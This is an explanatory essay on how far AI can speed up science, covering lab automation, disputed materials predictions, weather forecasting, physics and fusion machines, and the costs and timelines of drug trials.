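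Some of the missing skill is tacit, meaning experienced people use it without having written it down. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems that answered scientific questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work. In Ginkgo's first round, GPT-5 detected that results from supposedly identical reactions varied by more than 40 percent. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machine could dispense them accurately, and changed others to stop solids forming, and the typical variation on a plate fell to 17 percent. By the sample-size rule for noisy experiments, that drop cuts the repeats needed to detect a given difference by more than four-fifths.

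Published instructions often leave out details that matter. Cutts and colleagues tested four published aptamers for myoglobin, and none worked in their laboratory. The agents suggested several possible causes, including the salts in the solution and how the protein was attached to the beads, but the team kept the conditions fixed and did not find out which was right.

AI can already diagnose some failures if their causes show up in the data. The agents noticed, for example, that nearly all the DNA strands missing from one batch folded back on themselves, which had stopped the supplier's machines from making them. But the data would have contained no clue to the leaking gasket in McCarty's example. More cameras and sensors would help with such problems, but somebody has to guess what is worth recording.

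### Whether speed is the main problem

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) makes the optimistic case that AI will design a study and send it to a cloud laboratory at the press of a button. Robots with skilful hands would take over jobs such as handling mice and slicing tissue, and laboratories would run day and night. Biologists would make discoveries through huge amounts of trial and error, often without understanding why something works.

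A laboratory that runs around the clock has about four times as many working hours as one that runs 40 hours a week. With enough materials, it could produce four times as much, but the time to finish a single project would fall by less because cells already grow overnight. The robots Albergotti describes would matter most in animal research, which requires far more handling than work with bacteria.

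Several biologists made a different objection in comments on Malina's essay, published by Asimov Press. One wrote that speed is not the biggest obstacle, because good science mainly takes time, patience and thought. Another blamed unpredictability, saying that researchers lose weeks to problems a colleague could have solved by recommending a different chemical. A third found it insulting to suggest that biologists lack urgency, and said they would already work faster if they could.

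Biology is unpredictable, but that is also a reason to want faster rounds of experiments. If a laboratory needs five rounds to trace a fault, it will take about seven months with six-week rounds and about seven weeks with ten-day rounds. Google's agents could correct the failure of their first thrombin designs in the next round. Sharing failed results and unwritten advice would also help, and AI could make that advice easier to find.

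Faster experiments help less with choosing which problem to work on. One reader worried that biologists had spent 30 years improving antibody production in hamster cells when a different system might have been better. Malina replied that those small improvements had made antibodies far cheaper and more reliable to produce. Both could be true, and faster experiments alone would not have settled the question, because researchers would also have had to test the alternatives.

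Automated searches can also improve the wrong thing. The Illinois robots tested phytase in a mixture that contained a chemical to stop other enzymes from breaking it down. When the team later purified the best variants, they saw high activity only when one ingredient of that mixture was present. The search had found enzymes that worked well in the test, but animal feed would not normally contain that ingredient.

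## Materials, particle physics and other fields that need expensive machines

Physical science has some of the fastest feedback outside software and some of the slowest in any field. Meteorologists learn within days whether a forecast was right, but a physicist who predicts a very heavy particle may have to wait until the 2070s for a machine that could make it. Tests in biology are often slow because cells and animals take time to grow, while the delay in physics and engineering often comes from the machine a test needs.

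### Weather forecasting

For decades, weather forecasts came from supercomputers that solved the equations for air flow, heat and moisture step by step. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model that learned from past weather instead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the best physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on about 90 percent of the measures tested. ECMWF put its own AI model into daily use 15 months later.

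Testing a weather model costs very little. Developers can leave some past years out of the training data and see how well the model forecasts them, so they don't have to wait for new weather. Ten past years with two forecasts a day give 7,300 tests, which take about five days at a minute each.

The records are also long. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) describes a new reconstruction of more than 75 years of global weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* relays a colleague's point that AI forecasting became possible only after more than 50 years of work on simulations and on ways to combine readings from many sensors. AI is now taking over some of that work. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from observations, without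 a physics-based estimate of the current weather.

Feedback gets slower as forecasts reach further ahead. In December 2026 ECMWF announced an experimental AI model that forecasts two to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that the model matches the physics-based system across that range and predicts one important pattern of tropical storms about eight days further ahead. But success at this range depends on events that happen only a few times a year, so one year of forecasts is too little to judge the model. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing, but at three such events a year, those five years provide only 15 tests. Climate scientists have a harder problem, because nobody can check a forecast for 2075 until then, and the records contain no year as warm as the ones they want to predict.

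### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab dispute

Materials science also has large databases and good simulations, but someone has to make a material before anyone can test it. Software can calculate the energy of a proposed crystal. If no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy, the crystal should be stable. In 2023 GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, 380,000 of them stable.

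The same year, a team in Berkeley, California, reported on A-Lab, a laboratory where robots mix and heat powders while AI plans the recipes and interprets the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team said A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 50 years to try each of GNoME's stable candidates once.

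Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered crystals, in which two elements share the same positions at random. The predicted crystals were all ordered, with each element in its own positions, because disorder is hard to calculate. A-Lab identified its products from the way they scattered X-rays, and ordered and disordered versions can produce almost the same pattern.

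Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, published more data in December 2023 and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which explains that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. The corrected count is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent, and includes partly disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The correction still supports the claim that robots can make compounds quickly, but the team no longer claims to have discovered dozens of new ones.

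### How often predicted materials form

To test how reliable the databases are, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that were listed as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, November 2026). They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap. Six targets took a predicted form, and three of those were new compounds. Ten others were disordered, and 11 separated into a mixture of other substances.

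Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 compounds from groups of elements with no known three-element compounds, and none formed. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports making 7 of 16 targets in three days, but six of the seven had already appeared in the literature.

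| Test | Targets tried | Targets made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |

The predictions seem least reliable for combinations of elements that chemists know little about. In the 2026 test, ten targets came from groups of elements with no known three-element compound, and none formed as predicted. Slower methods might still produce some of the test's failed targets, since arc melting doesn't suit every compound. A better filter would also have avoided many failed attempts. An existing model estimates the risk of disorder from a compound's formula alone, and no target with a predicted risk above 50 percent formed as predicted.

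A stable compound may also be useless. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. The startup Discovered Materials asks AI models to find materials that would carry heat out of stacked computer chips. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models averaged between one and four new stable materials per run, but only one of these materials had a plausible recipe.

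### What automated materials laboratories have achieved

By 2026 A-Lab was running rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. Other groups have tried to learn more from each experiment. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues let AI agents run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents made good crystals and found that the best ones grew only between 650 and 690 °C. This shows that agents can learn from a small number of experiments, though scientists had already studied this material for decades.

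In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the literature and propose the first recipes for a film. A camera system scored each film within ten minutes. Of the 36 films made from the model's recipes, 9 were among the best found so far, compared with 3 of 36 made from recipes spread evenly over a wider range. The team ran each method only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. They then made a compound for which they could find no earlier report.

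Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, is the best-known company in this area. One founder, Liam Fedus, helped create ChatGPT, and the other, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led the work on GNoME. They want to train AI on the results of the company's own experiments, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. Their main goal is a material that carries electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than any known today. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile written for investors, reports that by mid-2026 the company had raised $300 million and found early customers in the chip industry but had not made a scientific breakthrough.

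In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which interprets X-ray patterns, the step that caused most of A-Lab's trouble. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Fedus also said that, surprisingly, soon after the company set up a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help. So thinking can become the bottleneck again in a fast laboratory, and more intelligence would help.

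### From a sample to a factory

A laboratory sample may weigh a gram, while a factory may need to make tons. A one-ton lump has a million times the volume of a one-gram lump of the same material, so it is about 100 times as wide. The time heat takes to spread through a solid grows with the square of its width. If the one-gram lump heats through in a minute, the one-ton lump takes 10,000 minutes, or about a week, and the outside may be ruined before the centre is hot enough. Engineers therefore have to design a new process instead of enlarging the old one.

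They also have to test that process on equipment close to full size. Duraisamy lists several bottlenecks that AI does little to remove, including the factory needed to test an idea at scale. If a pilot plant takes two years to build, and each design depends on what went wrong with the last, three versions take six years to build.

In 1987 physicists discovered a ceramic that carries electricity without resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. But the ceramic is brittle, and it carries large currents only if its crystals line up, so manufacturers had to learn to deposit it as a thin, aligned layer on long metal tapes. In 2021, 34 years after the discovery, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a powerful fusion magnet containing 267 kilometres of this tape. Part of the delay came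 from low demand while the tape was expensive. Even if an AI system had discovered the ceramic quickly, almost all of this work would have remained.

### Particle physics

Amodei gave particle physics as an example of a field that has plenty of theories but lacks data. In December 2015 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported a small excess of photon pairs, which might have come from an unknown particle. Theorists wrote more than 500 papers about what it could be. By August 2016 the collider had produced more data, and the excess had disappeared. Even if AI had written thousands more papers, physicists would still have had to wait eight months for the data.

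Some questions in physics need no new data. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists had used it successfully for decades without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof within about a month. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues add that the proof relies on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. The result solves half of a famous prize problem, and the other half is also mathematical.

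No mathematical proof can settle what dark matter is made of, or whether there are particles too heavy for today's machines to produce. CERN scheduled a shutdown of the Large Hadron Collider from mid-2026 to 2030 for an upgrade. By the early 2040s, the collider should have collected about ten times as much data as originally planned. Random error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times the data makes measurements only about three times as precise.

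CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider is the Future Circular Collider, which would run in a tunnel 91 kilometres around. Its first stage would measure known particles very precisely and cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN's 2025 feasibility study. CERN's member states expect to decide around 2028 whether to build it. Construction would start in the early 2030s, and the first collisions would follow in the second half of the 2040s. To search for much heavier particles, CERN would install a second machine in the same tunnel in the 2070s, with about six times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. An AI system could propose a theory of those heavier particles today, but physicists might have to wait almost 50 years to test it.

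### Fusion and the number of prototypes

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Engineers have known for decades roughly what a reactor needs, but they have built few large machines to test their designs. By 2025, only two tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped magnetic vessels, had run on the fuel mix planned for most fusion power plants. The table gives approximate dates and costs for four large machines.

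| Machine | Construction or project began | First operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendelstein 7-X, Germany | 1996 | 2015 | About €1 billion |
| National Ignition Facility, United States | 1997 | 2009 | $3.5 billion |
| ITER, France | 2010 | 2034 (planned) | More than €20 billion |
| SPARC, United States | 2021 | 2027 (planned) | Not published |

At ITER's pace, an engineer could work on two generations of machine in a career. Simulation helps by letting engineers reject bad designs before building anything. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X used computers to shape 50 twisted magnets that nobody could have designed by hand. The measured magnetic field matched the design to better than one part in 100,000. The machine also reduced one kind of heat loss as intended, but the designers had not been able to minimise turbulence, which carried away more heat than they had hoped.

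Simulations led scientists at the National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules, to expect that by 2012 they would get more energy from the fuel than the lasers delivered. They didn't succeed until December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and changes to the capsules and lasers. By then they had used machine learning to combine their simulations with the results of earlier shots, and the combined model had predicted a more than 70 percent chance of success. AI made the predictions much better, but it needed the results of those earlier shots to do so.

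### Why expensive machines discourage bold tests

Suppose a machine costs $10 billion, lasts 20 years and runs for 5,000 hours a year. Each hour then costs $100,000 before staff and electricity. To keep the machine busy, its owners share it among many users and schedule its time well in advance. For one recent year on the $10 billion James Webb Space Telescope, astronomers applied for about 78,000 hours, roughly nine times as many as were available.

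Having to book machine time slows down a series of experiments even if each one is short. If a project needs five one-hour measurements, each of which depends on the last, and users can apply for time only every six months, the project takes at least two years. Competition for time may also favour safe proposals, because a committee can more easily defend a project that is sure to produce a result.

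Owners also have good reason to fear damage. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round the Large Hadron Collider, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnets. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN ran the collider at little more than half its design energy until 2013. A test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing the $10 billion machine for a year has an expected cost of $500,000, compared with $20 for the same risk to a $20,000 furnace.

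Some managers reserve machine time for risky ideas. In 1995 Robert Williams, who ran the institute that operates the Hubble Space Telescope, used time reserved for the director to point the telescope at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days. Several astronomers had advised him not to. The picture showed about 3,000 galaxies and became one of the telescope's most important results. Reserving more time for such tests would speed up learning without a new machine, though more of the existing machines' time would produce nothing.

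### Getting more from each machine

When machine time is scarce, AI helps most immediately by getting more information from each hour. In 2019, physicists at CERN expected the upgraded collider to measure the strength of the Higgs boson's interaction with itself to within about 50 percent. By 2025 they expected about 30 percent, largely because machine learning had become better at recognising the particles produced in each collision. If all the error were random, they would have needed 2.8 times as much data to gain that precision without better analysis.

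AI can also help users prepare. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a controller entirely in simulation, so its early attempts used no machine time. They then used it on a real tokamak to hold the hot gas in several different shapes. At shared facilities, software could analyse each measurement quickly enough to choose the next one during the same booking, so a series of measurements that would otherwise take two years might fit into a day. The US laboratory SLAC is leading a project to turn research facilities into self-driving laboratories, according to AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026).

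Construction is harder to speed up. Jones counts particle accelerators among the machines of research, so his model implies that even brilliant AI adds little if the accelerators stay the same. AI can speed up design work, find errors in plans and keep track of thousands of suppliers, but engineers still have to dig tunnels, wind magnets and get planning permission. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 30 percent of what slows down commercial aviation, which would make progress at most 1.4 times faster. If robots become able to build factories and other robots, that limit would rise.

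A good idea can also make a huge machine unnecessary. In a tokamak of a given size and design, fusion power rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times as much power. SPARC uses magnets made from the ceramic tape and has about a fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. Its smaller size is the main reason its builders hope to finish in 6 years instead of 24. AI could shorten the wait for a prototype far more by finding more ideas like this one than by speeding up work on the existing design.

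## Which delays in testing drugs on people can be removed

Drug developers wait mostly for patients and the many organisations that have to agree before a patient can take a new drug. Some of this waiting is unavoidable, because a drug that takes a year to slow a disease needs at least a year of testing. Much of the rest comes from contracts, paperwork, funding and slow recruitment, which people could change.

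### From a target to an approved drug

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, the company gives it to people in three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a small group. In phase 2, they test whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

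The times and success rates in the table come from the industry group BIO, which followed drugs in trials from 2011 to 2020. The costs, in 2013 dollars, come from the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who surveyed drug companies.

| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that move on | Average cost per drug entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
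| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 91% | Small by comparison |

Multiplying the success rates gives 7.9 percent, so about one drug in 13 that enters Phase 1 reaches patients. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) uses the same figure.

BIO's times are longer than the FDA's figures for each phase, which are several months for Phase 1 and at most two years for Phase 2. Some drugs go through several trials in one phase. Companies also spend part of those ten years between phases, with no patient taking the drug, while they plan the next trial, make more of the drug and raise money.

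The best-known estimate of the cost of developing an approved drug is $2.6 billion, which IntuitionLabs (2026) traces to a 2014 analysis by DiMasi's group at Tufts University. Only about $1.4 billion of that is money companies spent, including on drugs that failed. The rest is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Faster trials would therefore make drugs cheaper to develop even if each trial cost as much as before. A 2020 study that used the public accounts of mostly smaller companies found a median cost of about $1 billion.

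### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called the trend Eroom's law because it is the reverse of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

Research tools improved enormously over the same period. OpenAI points to a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing and an 800-fold improvement in combinatorial chemistry, a way to make many molecules at once. Scannell and colleagues suggested four reasons why drug research became less productive anyway:

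- New drugs have to beat old ones, which are often good and cheap.
- Regulators add a requirement after each safety problem and seldom remove one.
- Companies spent heavily in the hope of being first.
- Researchers relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, whose author invests in young biotech companies, describes the rising cost of clinical development as the main cause. OpenAI reports that the average time a drug spent in trials grew from about 83 months in 2008–2013 to about 90 months in the following five years.

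The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell and other colleagues found in 2020 that the number of new drugs per dollar had risen modestly since then. They attributed much of the rise to better evidence about targets, especially from genetics, and to a shift towards rare diseases, where trials can be smaller. The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s. OpenAI writes that development costs still double about every nine years, but that describes the decades before 2010 much better than the years since. Research is still far less productive than in the 1960s, though, and several great technical advances failed to change that. An essay in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* predicted that AI wouldn't change it in the near term either.

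### How AI-designed drugs have fared

In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, far above the usual rate, but 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase 2, which is close to normal. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) concludes that AI has made molecules more drug-like without making them more likely to work.

That fits the data, but ten drugs are too few to confirm it. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The Phase 1 result would also be valuable by itself if it held up. Changing only the Phase 1 rate in the table, from 52 to 87.5 percent, raises the overall success rate from 7.9 to 13 percent. But some of the drugs counted were existing medicines that AI had matched to a new disease, and those are more likely to pass a safety test.

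By 2026 there were more results, and they were mixed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that the Phase 1 advantage might not last into later trials. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes companies that merged, cut costs and dropped drugs. The table includes the best-known failures and the three drugs that have got furthest.

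| Drug and company | Disease | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | No better than placebo in Phase 2 |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed in an early trial |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe in Phase 2, but with little sign of benefit; dropped |
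| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | In Phase 3, results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Scarring of the lungs | Promising in Phase 2, now in Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Succeeded in Phase 3, FDA decision due in early 2027 |

Rentosertib is the strongest test of AI so far, because AI chose both the target and the molecule. In the published Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference of about 119 millilitres is very uncertain. Given the published margins of error for the two groups, the true difference could be anything from just below zero to about 240 millilitres. Patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity, so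 a real gain would be remarkable, but the trial mainly tested safety. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* (2026), Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient the drug in September 2026 and expects the main results in October 2029.

Zasocitinib will probably get an FDA decision first. In its two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, declined to call a compound from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug" in an interview with the trade publication PharmaVoice. The drug's target was already known, and the FDA had approved another company's drug against it in 2022. Approval would show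 that computers can help design a very good molecule, but it would be little evidence that AI can find out what causes a disease, which is where most drugs fail.

More evidence is coming. Santoro (2026) calls 2026 the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3. That group won't include any from Isomorphic Labs, the company Google's parent set up to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors. Isomorphic had not put a drug into trials by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

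### Why fewer failures in Phase 2 are worth most

Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and David Shaywitz, called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" in their 2026 paper. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that raising success in the clinic, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect. Yet much work on AI concentrates on finding molecules, because good data are plentiful there.

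BIO's success rates and DiMasi's costs are enough for a rough version of the calculation, which assumes a 20 percent improvement at each stage. One approval takes on average 12.7 drugs in Phase 1, 6.6 in Phase 2 and 1.9 in Phase 3. Preclinical work, meaning everything before the first trial, costs about $51 million for each drug that reaches Phase 1.

| Stage | Saved per approved drug if the stage costs 20% less | Saved per approved drug if 20% fewer drugs fail there |
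|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | $129 million | Not calculated |
| Phase 1 | $64 million | $151 million |
| Phase 2 | $77 million | $447 million |
| Phase 3 | $98 million | $235 million |

The total cost is about $1.8 billion per approved drug, and cutting Phase 2 failures by a fifth would save almost a quarter of that. The saving is large because so many drugs fail in Phase 2, after the money for all their earlier work has been spent.

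The ranking depends on what counts as an equal improvement. Cutting Phase 2 failures by a fifth means raising the success rate from 29 to 43 percent, which is a large increase to expect. If AI instead raised the success rate at each stage by a fifth of its present value, Phase 3 would rank first, saving about $307 million, compared with $226 million for Phase 2. On either definition, better drugs would save much more than cheaper chemistry.

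### More drugs for the same patients

Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI, argued in October 2026 that AI will make drug research less productive for the next three to five years (*The Fruits of AI Drug Abundance*, summarised by Pearlman). AI lets small teams design molecules that once required large research departments. But the models work best on targets that scientists already understand, so companies produce many similar drugs. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each. He expects these programmes to compete for safety testing, manufacturing and trial patients, and many of the drugs to lose to existing treatments.

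The title echoes *The Fruits of Genomics*, a 2001 report by the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultants McKinsey, which Osborne covered at the time. It warned that the human genome would flood companies with untested drug targets, and that failures and costs would rise. Productivity did fall over the next decade.

Other data support Booth's point that drug companies crowd onto the same targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) finds that just 37 targets account for about a quarter of some 13,600 drug-target pairings. Companies tested about 100 new targets a year before the pandemic, but only 30 in 2024. a16z's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the typical number of drugs per target has risen from two or three to seven or eight over two decades. Most of that increase came before AI could design many drugs, so AI is adding to crowding that was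 already under way.

Suppose that 2,000 patients with some disease are willing to join Phase 2 trials each year, and that each trial needs 200. Companies can then test ten drugs a year, and about three will succeed. If AI triples the number of candidates, companies can still test only ten a year, and the rest have to wait. If AI instead raises the success rate to 43 percent, about four of the ten succeed with no extra patients. More candidates help only if companies can tell in advance which are best, and that depends on how well their laboratory tests predict which drugs will work in patients.

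Booth is writing about returns to investors, and he accepts that patients may gain when many companies compete to make the best drug. His forecast also assumes that the supply of trial patients stays fixed, but that supply is small partly because of how trials work today. Only about 7 percent of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial, often because their hospital isn't running a suitable one.

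### Where the time in a trial goes

A trial takes time for three reasons. Biology determines how long a drug needs to act and how long patients take to get better or worse. Statistics determines how many patients the trial needs, and finding them takes time. Rules and organisation add delays from contracts with each hospital, ethics reviews, and queues at the regulator.

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial should last 37 months from the first patient to the main results. Each patient takes the drug for 12 months, and that can be shortened only if doctors accept an earlier measurement. Most of the other 25 months are for recruitment. The trial needs about 320 patients from 47 hospitals, so if recruitment takes two years, the average hospital will enrol one patient every three and a half months. Generate's asthma drug has a similar schedule. The first patient joined in January 2026, and the company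 expects to finish enrolling its roughly 1,570 patients in the first half of 2028.

Recruitment is slow partly because suitable patients are rare, but poor organisation makes it slower. In a 2013 survey by Tufts, 11 percent of the sites in a typical trial enrolled nobody, and another 37 percent enrolled fewer patients than planned. Companies spend months setting up each of those sites. In Britain, setting up a commercial trial took more than 250 days, and in 2025 the government set a target of 150.

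Trials can also share a placebo group. If four companies each test a drug on 100 patients and compare them with 100 on placebo, they need 800 patients in total. A platform trial, which tests several drugs side by side, can compare all four drugs with the same 100 placebo patients, so it needs only 500.

The next table shows estimates of how fast a well-organised, well-funded programme could be. The estimates assume six months for Phase 1, six months to recruit for Phase 2, nine months to recruit for Phase 3, a total of five months for analysis, and a six-month FDA review. For the slowest drug, they also assume that Phase 2 uses an early marker that responds within a year.

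| | Benefit visible after 16 weeks | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and observing patients in Phases 2 and 3 | 8 months | 24 months | 72 months |
| Everything else | 32 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| Total | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 8.7 years |

The average is now 10.5 years. By this estimate, better organisation could remove more than half of that for many drugs, but much less for a drug that prevents a slow disease. Most of the remaining time would then go to watching patients, which by Amdahl's law limits any further speedup. Only a trustworthy early marker can shorten the time patients must be watched.

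### The Covid vaccines

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence of how fast trials can go when money is no obstacle. Moderna's vaccine went from a genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in 340 days.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on the vaccine's sequence |
| 16 March | Phase 1 begins |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins |
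| 22 October | The last of about 30,000 volunteers joins |
| 16 November | First results, based on 95 cases of Covid, 90 of them in the placebo group |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Moderna and the government saved most of the time by overlapping steps that companies normally do in order. Phases 2 and 3 each began before the previous phase had finished. Factories made doses before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked. The FDA reviewed data as they came in and finished with the application in 18 days, which would normally take most of a year.

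Other parts of the trial could not be shortened. Volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers started counting cases two weeks after the second. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. The gap between doses and the safety follow-up account for about 88 of the 126 days between the start of Phase 3 and Moderna's application. The researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid, which happened quickly because the virus was widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

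Few drugs could be developed this quickly. Scientists had studied related viruses and mRNA for years before 2020, and had worked out how to stabilise the protein the vaccine uses. Moderna enrolled about 350 healthy volunteers a day, which is more than rentosertib's trial needs in total. The vaccine prevented 94 percent of cases, while most drugs have much smaller effects. To get through trials in about a year, as Amodei hopes, even a very effective drug would have to work fast and have plenty of patients willing to take part.

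Running phases in parallel is expensive, too. If companies started Phase 3 for every drug in Phase 2 without waiting for the results, they would run 6.6 Phase 3 trials per approval instead of 1.9. At $255 million each, the extra trials would add $1.2 billion per approved drug, though companies could save some of that by stopping trials early. They would also give thousands more patients drugs that don't work. Overlapping the phases was clearly worth it in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, but it probably isn't for another psoriasis drug.

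### The case that much of the delay is a choice

A group of writers and researchers want many more clinical trials at lower cost, a goal they call "clinical trial abundance". Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares trials to housing, where architects already know how to design homes but planning rules stop people from building them. Similarly, AI can design better molecules without making them any easier to test.

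The essay also argues that slow trials hold back AI itself. To design good drugs, models need rich data from people, especially from small early studies, and expensive trials keep those data scarce. High costs also discourage companies from testing drugs that would probably work. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, for which animal tests are good but trials need so many patients that few companies invest. This argument is strong because it connects trial reform to the failures in Phase 2. More early trials would show which laboratory tests predict what happens in patients.

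Britain's RECOVERY trial is probably the best example of what simpler trials can do. It enrolled its first Covid patient nine days after the researchers drafted the plan. Ordinary hospital staff recruited patients and filled in one short form for each, and much of the remaining data came from health records. In under three months, the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It had advantages that most trials don't, since doctors already knew the drug's side effects and the outcome, death within 28 days, was known quickly. But trials could also use short forms and fast approval outside a pandemic.

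OpenAI agrees that the bottleneck is trials, not FDA review, which fell from 26.6 months in 1992 to 9.9 months. It wants governments to invest in trial capacity and make medical data easier to use, a more modest programme than rewriting the rules. It cites an estimate that AI tools for designing trials and finding patients could cut the time in trials by more than 20 percent. That would save almost two years from BIO's figure of 9.2 years, but it is a forecast. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) profiles Formation Bio, a company trying to speed up trials this way.

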